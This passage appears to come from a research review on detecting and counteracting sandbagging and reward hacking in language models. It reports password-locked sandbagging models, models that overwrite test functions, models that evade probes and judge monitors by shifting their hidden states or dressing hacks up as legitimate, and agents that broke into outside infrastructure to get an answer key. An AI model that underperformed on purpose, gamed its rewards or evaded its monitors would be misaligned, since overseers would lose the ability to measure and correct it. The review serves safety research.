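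They also helped distinguish hiding knowledge from forgetting it. Dingeto used unlearning, which trains a model to lose chosen knowledge, on the same Gemma model. The share of questions on which its recognized answer was right fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for questions it had never known. The share was 0.93 for the password-locked model. A probe of this kind can't distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge the model never had, but an evaluator looking for sandbagging mainly needs to know whether the model has the knowledge now.

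Dingeto's comparison works question by question. An evaluator could bring it closer to the expected-versus-actual test by counting how often the recognized answer is right and comparing that with the model's score. This would work only for questions with a set of candidate answers, and it would require a copy of the model from before the suspect training, because Dingeto calibrated the detector on such a copy.

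### A large mismatch in an honest model

A model's answers can be much less accurate than its hidden states would allow, even when it isn't sandbagging. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 proposed conclusions, half of which followed from their premises, and asked whether each one did. The model answered "yes" every time and so scored 50%. A linear probe on the model's hidden states classified 89.8% correctly when tested on forms of argument that it hadn't seen in training.

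An evaluator who treated the probe's accuracy as the model's ability would expect a score of about 1,078, but the actual score was 600. That gap is far larger than chance would explain, yet nobody had trained or told this model to underperform. The model's output probabilities favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but "yes" was always the more probable answer. When the researchers required a wider margin before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect.

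The 8-billion-parameter model had a different problem. It gave neither a "yes" nor a "no" in 113 of its 1,200 replies. Its replies scored 84.8%, compared with 94.2% when the researchers read the answer from its output probabilities. Those 113 replies could account for the whole difference.

An evaluator who finds a shortfall should therefore check the output probabilities and the answer format before suspecting the model of sandbagging. If moving one threshold restores most of the score, the shortfall has a simpler explanation than deceit. The formula for the standard deviation also applies only when the model's successes on different questions are independent, and they weren't here because one fault affected every answer.

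### Probes for deception and sandbagging

Other probes look for deception directly. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested them on models told to underperform. It trained a probe on simple true and false statements made by a model pretending to be honest or dishonest, then applied the probe to evaluations. On a set of hacking exercises, telling Llama 3.3 70B to do badly reduced its success rate from 46% to 26%. The probe separated deliberate failures from honest attempts with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.74 for a language model that read the transcripts.

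These results rest on just 17 deliberate failures. The hidden states also contained information about the instruction to fail, so the probe may have detected the instruction instead of the decision to underperform. When the researchers trained four models to underperform without an instruction in the prompt, the probes did worse, though by different amounts for different models.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar drop on a larger scale. They trained 13 reasoning models with hidden behaviours, including some that underperform on mathematics questions in English but not in other languages. Each model's reasoning mentions the behaviour, but the model denies it when asked. They tested whether detectors could recognize these denials as lies, using balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing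 gives 0.5.

Two probes and a detector based on output probabilities each had a median balanced accuracy between 0.81 and 0.85 on models that were only prompted to lie. On the trained models, their medians fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs. The experiment tested lies about sandbagging, so a probe for deliberately wrong answers might do better or worse.

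Cooney and colleagues also corrected an influential result for deception probes. The original paper reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false-alarm rate of 1%. After Cooney and colleagues fixed an error in how the code set the threshold, the probes caught 73%.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested ten detection methods in an auditing game, which was closer to a real evaluation. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tasks unless given a password. A blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tasks, without knowing how the red team had made them. It could compare the five models with a small model known to be honest.

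In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, change prompts and use probes, but couldn't train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three benign models and judged one of the sandbaggers to be the only model fit to deploy. In the second phase it could train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly. The table shows how each method performed. The researchers tried the methods marked "afterwards" only after they knew which models were sandbagging, so success with them would be weaker evidence.

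| Type | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Reading transcripts | Missed one sandbagger and raised many false alarms |
| Outputs | Prompts meant to improve performance | Benign models sometimes improved as much |
| Outputs | Prompts meant to reveal the hidden behaviour (partly afterwards) | Sandbaggers incriminated themselves no more than benign models |
| Internals | Deception probes | Correctly indicated one sandbagger but not the other, with false alarms |
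| Internals | Sandbagging probes (afterwards) | About as useful as deception probes |
| Internals | Noise in the weights (afterwards) | Some improvement in sandbaggers, but not a reliable difference |
| Internals | Sparse autoencoders (afterwards) | Some suspicious features, but unclear whether they would have helped |
| Training | One correct answer from the same task | Restored both sandbaggers, but benign models sometimes improved too |
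| Training | One correct answer from a different task | Worked on the model that sandbagged broadly but not on the selective one |
| Training | Training to stop refusing requests | Restored neither sandbagger |

The blue team also informally compared expected and actual performance. It expected all the models to be more capable than the small reference model, so it grew suspicious of a benign model that was no more capable. The team had overestimated that model's ability, like the probe that overstated the chance of success by 10 points.

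Deception probes were arguably the best method of the first phase. They gave one sandbagger high scores on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The team had no principled way to determine what score to expect from an honest model on the same task.

Taylor and colleagues had only ten models, including those from a practice game, and one blue team, so they give no general detection rate. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) later found some signal where the blue team hadn't, using adapters that train a model to report behaviours it has learned. With one of these adapters, the game's two sandbaggers reported some kind of sandbagging more often than other models, though they didn't describe their specific behaviour.

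### Recognizing the model or the mistake

A detector can seem to find sandbagging by picking up something that accompanies it. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, describes detectors that picked up which model wrote the text. The researchers trained probes on embeddings of deceptive and honest text, then used them to look for sandbagging in models' answers. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed answers from different models, but 2% when the sandbagging and honest answers came from the same model.

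The probes had learned to recognize which model was writing. They could separate the answers of two honest models with high accuracy. If most of the deceptive examples come from one model, a probe can score well just by recognizing that model's style.

Lin and colleagues found another problem when one language model rated how suspicious another's answers were. Correct answers tended to be rated less suspicious than wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.66 between suspicion and correctness. Sandbagging always involves wrong or incomplete answers, so a monitor that only marks mistakes will seem to detect it. The same monitor will also flag an honest model that gets hard questions wrong.

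The researchers ask for three controls in future work, and each would apply to a shortfall between expected and actual success:

- **The same model.** Compare sandbagging and honest answers from one model. A password-locked model should fall short of its prediction without the password and meet it with the password.
- **Correctness.** Compare deliberate mistakes with honest ones. A detector that responds only to mistakes can't separate them.
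- **Honest against honest.** Compare two models that are both trying. If the weaker one shows a larger shortfall, the probe has misjudged its ability.

The deception probes in the auditing game partly pass these controls. For one sandbagger, the probe scores were higher without the password than with it, and the difference remained after Taylor and colleagues accounted for whether the answers were correct. But the comparison failed for the other sandbagger, and benign models also set off the probes.

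Lin and colleagues propose checking whether a model behaves consistently across contexts. Their method caught 67% of sandbagging while wrongly flagging 5% of honest cases. This suggests that the same model's answers can contain a usable signal that the probes missed.

Sandbagging may be easier to detect over a whole evaluation than on a particular question, because it can be hard to tell which questions a model got wrong on purpose. In a small experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model told to underperform, a researcher used two methods to identify those questions. One compared the model's answers with those it gave when told to be honest, and the other added noise to its weights to see whether the right answer returned. The methods agreed on only 82 of 153 questions.

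### Recovering the ability instead

An evaluator who can get a model to show its ability may not need to predict the missing score. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added random noise of increasing strength to models' weights. Honest models got worse, but sandbagging models sometimes got better, probably because the noise disrupted the mechanism that made them underperform before it damaged their ability. The method requires no probe or estimate of success. It recovered the full performance of Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters, in a setting where nobody had told it to underperform.

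The effect was weaker in the auditing game. Taylor and colleagues divided the best accuracy with noise by the accuracy without it. The ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it wasn't. At those averages, a model that scored 50% without noise would rise to about 55% if it was sandbagging and 52% if it wasn't, which is too small a difference to settle an individual case. They also had to run each task many times with different noise.

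Changes to a model can be more targeted than random noise. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model was told to fail. Switching these heads off recovered more of the suppressed accuracy than switching off random ones in all four models tested, and lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But the researchers found the heads by comparing each model's activity under honest and sandbagging instructions, which an evaluator couldn't do without knowing how to get honest answers.

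Fine-tuning gave the best results in the auditing game. The blue team trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution from the evaluation and then tested it again. This restored the broad sandbagger to at least its unlocked performance. After the game, the same method raised the selective sandbagger's score on the hacking test by about 35 percentage points, while its password unlocked only 13. The improvement can therefore overstate how much a model was holding back.

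Taylor and colleagues favour training models to recover ability over detecting sandbagging because it is an easier problem. A detector has to catch sandbaggers without accusing honest models, whereas training only has to ensure that no model performs below its capability. It does no harm if honest models improve too. The evaluator gets a better measurement of a dangerous capability whatever the reason for the original score.

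Training on demonstrations works best on tasks with clear right answers. On open-ended research, nobody may be able to write a perfect demonstration. Outside evaluators also often can't train the model. Password-locked models may be unusually easy to restore to full performance. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier test models and argues that better ones should keep withholding their knowledge even under further training. The success with one demonstration may therefore not carry over to a model that sandbags for reasons of its own.

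There is still reason to detect sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute's public summary of the game, points out that a sandbagging model may also be deceptive in other ways. Restoring its score on one evaluation would not show whether it is.

An evaluator could use the score after fine-tuning as the expected score and the original score as the actual one. This would replace the probe's prediction with a measurement, but the evaluator would still need to know how much an honest model improves. One benign model in the game gained 10 percentage points on a set of difficult science questions. On a 200-question evaluation, that would be 20 more correct answers, the same gap that the overconfident probe produced for an honest model.

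## What happens to the signal when training acts on it?

The tests for sandbagging and reward hacking read the model without changing it. A developer with an accurate probe for success may also want to use it to improve the model, especially on tasks that no program can grade. The table lists four uses of a probe, ordered by how much they affect what the model learns.

| Use | What the probe's score does | What the model learns from it |
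|---|---|---|
| Reading | Informs an overseer | Nothing |
| Choosing | Picks one of several finished attempts | Nothing |
| Baseline | Comes off the reward to reduce noise | The same as without it, with less noise |
| Reward | Takes the place of the grader's verdict | To raise the score |

### Baseline or reward

In the policy-gradient formula, (R − b) ∇log π(y|x), the baseline b averages out if it doesn't depend on the attempt y, as the derivation for POISE showed. A policy with only two possible answers makes this concrete. Suppose it gives the first answer with probability p, and a single weight sets the log-odds of that choice. Averaged over both answers, the formula becomes

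p(1 − p)[(R₁ − b) − (R₂ − b)] = p(1 − p)(R₁ − R₂),

and the baseline cancels.

Suppose the first answer is right but plainly written, and the second is wrong but phrased like the right answers the probe learned from. The grader scores them 1 and 0, while the probe scores them 0.7 and 0.95. If the model gives the first answer with probability p = 0.5, the grader's scores produce an average update of 0.25 × (1 − 0) = 0.25, whatever the baseline, and the right answer becomes more probable. If the probe's scores replace the grader's, the average update is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.95) = −0.0625, and the wrong answer becomes more probable. Even if the probe ranks nearly every other pair correctly, training will make the answers it overrates more common.

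Choosing the highest-scoring of several finished attempts doesn't change the policy, but it also favours the probe's mistakes. Suppose the model always gets a question wrong, and the probe badly overrates 2% of the wrong answers. An overseer who reads one attempt has a 2% chance of seeing an overrated answer. With 16 attempts, the chance of at least one overrated answer is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28%, and a program that picks the highest score will pick it.

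### The Countdown study

In the Stanford course report *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) compared these uses for a single probe. Their model played Countdown, an arithmetic game in which it gets three or four small integers and a target, and must write an equation that uses each integer once to reach the target. They started with a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on worked examples. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, its accuracy on a 50-problem test had risen from 28.6% to 53.5%.

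The main probe reads the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's reasoning and predicts whether the next equation will be right. On problems from outside the training data, its AUROC rose from 0.912 before reinforcement learning to 0.982 after. Differences in difficulty between problems don't explain the increase, because the average AUROC within single problems also rose, from 0.882 to 0.927. But the model may already have found its equation by the end of its reasoning, so the probe's task is closer to checking an answer than forecasting one.

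Many attempts contained several answers, and 490 began with a right equation and ended with a wrong one. A similar probe, read as the model began each answer, averaged 0.856 at the first answer and 0.154 at the last. Yeung and Ramaswamy see no sign here that the model secretly retains the right answer. A less reassuring reading is that the model wrote the last answer even though its hidden state indicated that the answer was probably wrong.

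Steering along the probe's direction did no more than steering along a random one. At three strengths, the difference in accuracy was −7, +2 and −3 percentage points. Each test used only 97 unfinished attempts, so differences of this size could be due to chance, and the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Picking the attempt with the highest probe score out of 16 raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. Stopping at the first attempt that scored above 0.95 was as accurate and took 6.3 attempts on average. When the model answered only if the probe score was above 0.86, which happened about half the time, 98% of its answers were right.

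Yeung and Ramaswamy then trained the model for another 100 steps with the probe's output as the only reward. The average probe score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 57% to 32%. Accuracy showed little sign of falling for roughly the first 30 steps. In a second run, which started from the model as it was before reinforcement learning, accuracy began falling at once, and the model's first answers ended up 22 percentage points less accurate.

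The model had learned to write in a particular style. In the second run, every response contained at least three of seven kinds of stock phrasing, such as "step by step" or "therefore", compared with 15% of responses from the ordinarily trained model. Given 62, 58, 89 and 68 and a target of 25, it answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which equals 84, not 25. The probe had learned from attempts in which such phrasing was correlated with right answers, and that correlation disappeared once training rewarded the phrasing.

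After the first of these runs, steering along the probe's direction at the middle strength gave an accuracy 8 points higher than steering along a random direction. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that training had made the probe's direction partly causal, and report that another direction that predicts correctness had no such effect. The evidence is thin, because at the highest strength the random direction gave the higher accuracy, by 5 points. Even at the middle strength, steering along the probe's direction gave 25.3%, hardly more than the 23.7% without steering, so most of the 8-point difference arose because steering along the random direction lowered accuracy.

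They worked out how to use the probe as a baseline but didn't test this. They did test two compromises. In one, the reward was the grader's score multiplied by the probe's. A wrong answer could earn at most 0.1, the grader's credit for a readable but wrong equation, and accuracy didn't collapse. But among right answers, the model still earned more for those the probe scored higher. In the other, the model made eight attempts per problem, and only the four with the highest probe scores were used in the update. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, so the probe still changed the model's style even though the grader set the reward. Accuracy rose by 2.8 and 1.5 points, gains that could be due to chance.

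The results for reading and choosing held in a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. The probe's AUROC was 0.974, picking the best of 16 attempts gained 8.6 points, and accuracy was 93% when the model answered about half the time. Yeung and Ramaswamy couldn't repeat the analysis of changed answers, because the larger model almost never gave more than one answer. They also didn't repeat the steering or the training with the probe as the reward, so the evidence for the collapse comes from two runs of a very small model.

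### Penalizing what a monitor flags

A developer who has a grader can make more limited use of a monitor by keeping the grader's reward and penalizing attempts that look like reward hacks. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B and mostly programming problems. A program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests. It learned to do so in every unmonitored run, although nothing in the prompt suggested it.

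The researchers compared two kinds of monitor, a probe trained on examples of hacking from other settings and a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read the response. They set both to flag about 5% of honest responses. Even with a penalty for each flagged response, the model still learned to hack in most runs.

To find out how accurate a monitor has to be, Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the responses' true labels. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher. The model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but a real monitor tends to miss the same kinds of response every time.

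The rewards show roughly what accuracy is needed when mistakes are random. With a penalty of 3 points and a monitor that is right with probability a, a hack earns 3.5 − 3a on average. Honest attempts succeeded about 35% of the time when hacking began to spread, so an honest attempt earns

0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3(1 − a) = 3a − 1.45.

At 90% accuracy, the hack earns 0.8 and the honest attempt 1.25. The two are equal at 82.5% accuracy, and below that hacking earns more. A different penalty or success rate would move this threshold. For a real monitor, no accuracy measured in advance is enough, because the model's behaviour changes during training.

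The models evaded the probe in two stages. First they settled on hacks that the probe had been bad at recognizing from the start. Later their hidden states shifted, so that the same text scored lower than it would have in the original model. The probe caused this shift even though it affected training only through the penalty. The models that were trained against the judge learned to make hacks look legitimate. In monitored runs, 29% of hacks had an explanation after the code, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. These tricks also lowered the accuracy of three other judges that were not used in training.

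Optimizing a model against a monitor can weaken the monitor. This happened in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), where the model's representations moved across a fixed probe's decision boundary.

The effect on the signal depends on how training uses the monitor. Wong and colleagues compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and screening, which drops flagged attempts from the update. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking but came with larger shifts in the hidden states. With the heaviest proportional penalty, 40% of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Screening with the probe prevented the shift completely, probably because dropped attempts contribute nothing to the update, which leaves little pressure to lower the score. But hacks that the probe misses still earn full reward under screening,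 and some runs learned to hack that way.

A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment suppressed hacking well. Its readings stayed reliable only when the new run repeated the data order of one of those earlier runs, which is rarely practical. Stronger judges held up better than weaker ones that had looked equally accurate before training. Easier problems also helped, because honest work then earned reward more often. With the easiest set, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack.

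The researchers applied these lessons to two other environments, using lower alarm thresholds, easier problems, screening for the probe and a stronger judge. The table shows the change in the hacking rate, in percentage points, compared with no monitor.

| Environment | Hack | Improved probe | Improved judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | −22.4 | −23.2 |
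| Biographies | Inventing facts to add detail | −9 | −86.2 |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. On biographies, the probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during the model's training.

The researchers studied one small model that answered without written reasoning, and they knew each loophole in advance. Their probes were built to detect hacking rather than expected success. A model could use the same two kinds of evasion against a penalty based on the gap between expected acceptance and correctness. It could favour hacks that the correctness probe scores too highly, or change the hidden states that the probe reads.

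### Drift without any pressure on the probe

A probe can also become inaccurate even when training doesn't use its output. Training changes the weights that produce the hidden states, while the probe's weights stay fixed. If the information moves to a different direction in those states, the old probe no longer detects it, even though a newly trained one could.

When training improves a model, a probe fitted earlier gives probabilities that are too low, even if right and wrong attempts still produce the same hidden states as before. Suppose the probe is fitted when the model solves 25% of its problems, and training raises this to 50%. The odds of success go from 1:3 to 1:1, so the odds implied by every reading should triple, and a reading of 0.5 should be 0.75. The AUROC stays the same, so a test of ranking wouldn't reveal the problem. In a check for sandbagging, this probe would predict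 too few right answers and could hide a real shortfall.

Measurements of drift vary widely. In Yeung and Ramaswamy's experiment, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning had an AUROC of 0.953 on the model afterwards, compared with 0.982 for a new probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, studied a probe that reads which task the prompt has assigned to a given name. Its accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714 over a run of reinforcement learning on code. Refitting the probe at the end raised accuracy to 0.792, recovering about half of the loss, but the rest of the information had become harder for a linear probe to read.

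Other kinds of continued training can damage probes to different degrees. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probe performance fell nearly to chance within 1,500 further training steps, and correcting for a rotation of the hidden states reversed about half of the drift. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict a model's success on benchmarks during pretraining. One kind of probe, fitted at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 at the last checkpoint, while another kind's AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints.

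A probe may keep working after training only because the model has hardly changed. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), reinforcement learning changed a safety probe's AUROC by at most 0.002. But the hidden states before and after training were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998, so the paper draws no general conclusion about reinforcement learning.

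Refitting a probe during training can keep it accurate. Choi and colleagues checked POISE's probe every 40 steps and found no loss of accuracy as the policy improved. Refitting requires a steady supply of graded attempts, which an overseer may not have once the model is in use.

### Rewarding outcomes and motivated reasoning

Training on outcomes alone may also distort how a model reasons about its own conduct. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, starts from an incident described by Wong and colleagues, in which agents running on an internal OpenAI model broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answer key for a cybersecurity benchmark. Baum asks why a model that seems to understand its safety instructions would act against them, and looks for an explanation in its incentives.

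In Baum's analysis, an agent earns reward for completing a mission and is penalised when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Suppose completing the mission earns 1, the penalty is also 1, and the agent completes 90% of missions when it breaks the rule and 50% when it follows the rule. If the chance of detection is d, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − d on average and following it earns 0.5, so breaking it earns more whenever d is below 0.4. Training can then favour a model that treats safety rules as obstacles to get around over one that treats them as evidence of what the developers want.

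Baum argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning for similar reasons, even if nobody grades the reasoning. Motivated reasoning means arguing towards a conclusion because of what the conclusion brings, whatever the evidence. The policy-gradient formula shows how this can happen. An attempt y consists of reasoning z followed by an action a, so

∇log π(y|x) = ∇log π(z|x) + ∇log π(a|x, z),

and the reward multiplies both terms. Suppose the model breaks a rule more often after writing that the rule doesn't apply to the present case. If breaking the rule pays, training makes that sentence more probable too, although the grader never reads it.

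This is an argument about incentives, and its force depends on how often real training rewards violations. It has some experimental support from *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (Howe and Carroll, 2025), which found that motivated reasoning increased during reinforcement learning. Motivated reasoning can also spread without reinforcement learning. *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation* (Koghuashvili, 2026) found that three models picked it up by imitating the responses of a model that already reasoned this way. This could happen even when the responses dealt only with dilemmas in which neither choice broke a rule.

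An overseer needs to know whether the distortion reaches the model's internal estimates. If the hidden states still encode that an action is wrong while the model defends it in writing, a correctness probe could catch what a reader of the reasoning would miss. But the model's later hidden states also depend on the reasoning it has already written, so a persuasive excuse could raise the estimate too.

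*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) offers some evidence that hidden states keep a trace of what actually caused an answer. When hints were added to multiple-choice questions, models sometimes switched to the hinted option and justified it without mentioning the hint. Probes could identify these cases from hidden states both before and after the written reasoning. But detecting motivated reasoning doesn't show that the model's estimate of the right answer is still intact. Distorted reasoning also isn't an inevitable result of a flawed reward, since Beigi and colleagues' coding model became more candid with training, defending fewer of its hacks as correct.

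Reward can also change an estimate indirectly, through behaviour that depends on it. Suppose a model holds back a hack that the grader would accept because it estimates that the hack is unlikely to be correct. It earns less reward by holding back, so training favours any change that stops it from doing so. The model might stop acting on the estimate, which would leave a gap between its estimates of correctness and acceptance that an overseer could find. Or its estimate of correctness for such hacks might rise, which would close the gap. Both changes earn the same reward. To tell them apart, researchers could follow a fixed set of wrong answers through training, with and without a reward for defending them, and read a correctness probe before and after the written reasoning. They would have to refit the probe at each checkpoint on neutral questions with known answers, because ordinary drift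 in the model's representations could otherwise look like a change in the estimate.
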